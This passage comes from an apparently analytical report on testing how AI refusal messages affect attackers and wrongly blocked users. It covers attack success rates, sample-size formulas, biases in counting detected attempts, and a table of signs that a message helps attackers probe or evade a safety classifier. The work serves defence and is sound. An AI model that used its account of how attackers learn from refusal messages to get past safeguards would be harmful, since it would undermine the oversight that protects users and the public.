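The attack success rate alone can hide an improvement in attackers' efficiency. Suppose 100 attackers get up to five attempts each. With the old message, 30 succeed, on their third attempt on average, so the group makes 30 × 3 + 70 × 5 = 440 attempts, or 14.7 per success. With the new message, 39 succeed, on their second attempt on average, so the group makes 383 attempts, or 9.8 per success. The success rate has risen by 9 percentage points, and the number of attempts per success has fallen by a third. Leaving out attackers who never succeeded would understate the number of attempts per success.

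For legitimate users, the main measure is recovery, the share of wrongly blocked people who still finish their task. The effort they need to finish it also matters. When Man and colleagues kept the decisions fixed and improved only the messages, guardrail checks per completed legitimate task fell from 36.0 to 26.4. The company should also measure how many blocked users appeal, how many appeals succeed and how long appeals take. Simulated users have little reason to appeal, so useful figures on appeals will come mostly from a limited release.

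### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 30.3 to 39.3 percent, the effect of untrained explanations in the FORK tests, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of independent trials for each message is

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
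= \frac{7.84 \times 0.450}{0.09^2} \approx 435.
$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The table applies the formula to other differences.

| Comparison | Rates | Trials per message |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate recovery, trained and fixed messages | 79.2% and 58.1% | 72 |
| Attack success, untrained explanation and fixed message | 39.3% and 30.3% | 435 |
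| Attack success, an invented 5-point rise | 35.3% and 30.3% | 1,380 |
| Attack success, FORK and fixed message | 31.1% and 30.3% | 52,000 |

A small test can therefore lead a company to conclude that a message helps users and does no harm, even if it also helps attackers. With 72 trials of each kind, the company would probably detect the large benefit to legitimate users but would have only about a 1 in 5 chance of detecting the 9-point rise in attack success.

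A company can try to rule out a rise above some limit, but no test of practical size can prove that a message has no effect at all. If the message makes no difference, about 1,320 trials per message give an 80 percent chance that a 95 percent confidence interval will exclude a rise of 5 percentage points or more.

The trials must be independent. Five attempts by one attacker at one task should count as a single trial, because the attacker learns from each attempt and some tasks are easier than others. If the results of attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, then 435 attempts spread over 87 tasks would give about as much information as 145 independent ones.

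Running each task with both messages can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the explanation turns failure into success in 17 percent of tasks and success into failure in 8 percent, about 240 tasks would be enough. The company has to estimate these percentages from a pilot test. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that a common shortcut for paired tests gives only half the required number when the two rates are close.

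Repeating each task also helps, because a language model may behave differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise to comparisons between models than the choice of questions does. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that the usual formula for error bars becomes unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

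### Why fewer attempts don't prove deterrence

A fall in detected attempts after release doesn't by itself show that a company's message is deterring people, because the number detected depends on both how many attempts people make and how many the safeguards recognize. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a week and the classifier catches 80 percent. The company detects 800, and 200 get through. If attackers learn from the new message and still make 1,000 attempts, but the classifier now catches only half, the company detects 500. Detections have fallen by more than a third, while the number of attempts that get through has risen from 200 to 500.

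The company can check for this by sending known attacks through its own service and measuring how many the classifier catches. Dividing the 500 detected attempts by the new detection rate of 50 percent gives 1,000 total attempts, so attackers haven't given up. The planted attacks must include current techniques. If the company used only old ones, which the classifier still caught 80 percent of the time, it would estimate 625 attempts and conclude that deterrence was working.

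Detected attempts can also fall because attackers need fewer probes, have opened accounts the company hasn't linked to them, or have moved to another company's model. Companies also often change a policy after an unusual surge in attacks, when attacks would probably have fallen anyway.

A random trial on live accounts removes the timing problem, but attackers can still bias the results. The company should assign messages by account, or by organization for business customers, so that the same person doesn't see both messages. Attackers who move from warned accounts to unwarned ones will make the warning look more effective than it is. Attackers who share what they learned from a revealing message will improve against both groups, making the message look less harmful than it is. Comparing each group with its own past, as Gonzalez-Navarro did, helps reveal both problems. Exchanging counts with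 other AI companies would help show whether attackers had moved to their services.

### Signs of a bad policy after release

| Sign | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer probes per success | The message or another part of the response reveals what to change | Restore the old response, then test each added detail separately |
| More requests just inside a stated limit | Attackers are using the limit as a target | Name the area but not the limit, and check whether several allowed requests add up to a forbidden one |
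| More users claiming to meet a stated condition | The message invites claims that nobody can check | Require evidence or remove the condition |
| More appeals, but fewer that succeed | Attackers are using appeals to learn why a request failed | Stop giving specific reasons and limit appeals per account |
| Wrongly blocked users rewording repeatedly or leaving | The message gives them too little to act on | Add the category and a way to report mistakes |
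| Fewer attempts in one area and more in another | Attackers have changed tasks | Extend reviews to both areas without revealing which sessions they cover |
| Warned users continuing as often as unwarned ones | Attackers doubt the warning or don't fear the penalty | Publish audited review rates, or increase reviews and penalties |

Each sign can have a cause other than the new message. Requests just inside a limit may come from legitimate users who read the help page and followed it, so staff should read a sample before changing anything. The number of probes per success may fall because someone posted a new jailbreak online. If the company keeps showing the old message to a random group of accounts, it can check whether attackers in that group improved at the same time. An improvement that appears first among accounts with the new message and reaches the others days later suggests that the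 message caused it.

How much evidence a company should wait for depends on how much harm an attack could do. It can let a test of spam refusals run until it has several hundred results. In biology, where a few successful attacks could be disastrous, it should restore the old message at the first credible sign that the new one helps attackers, and investigate afterwards.
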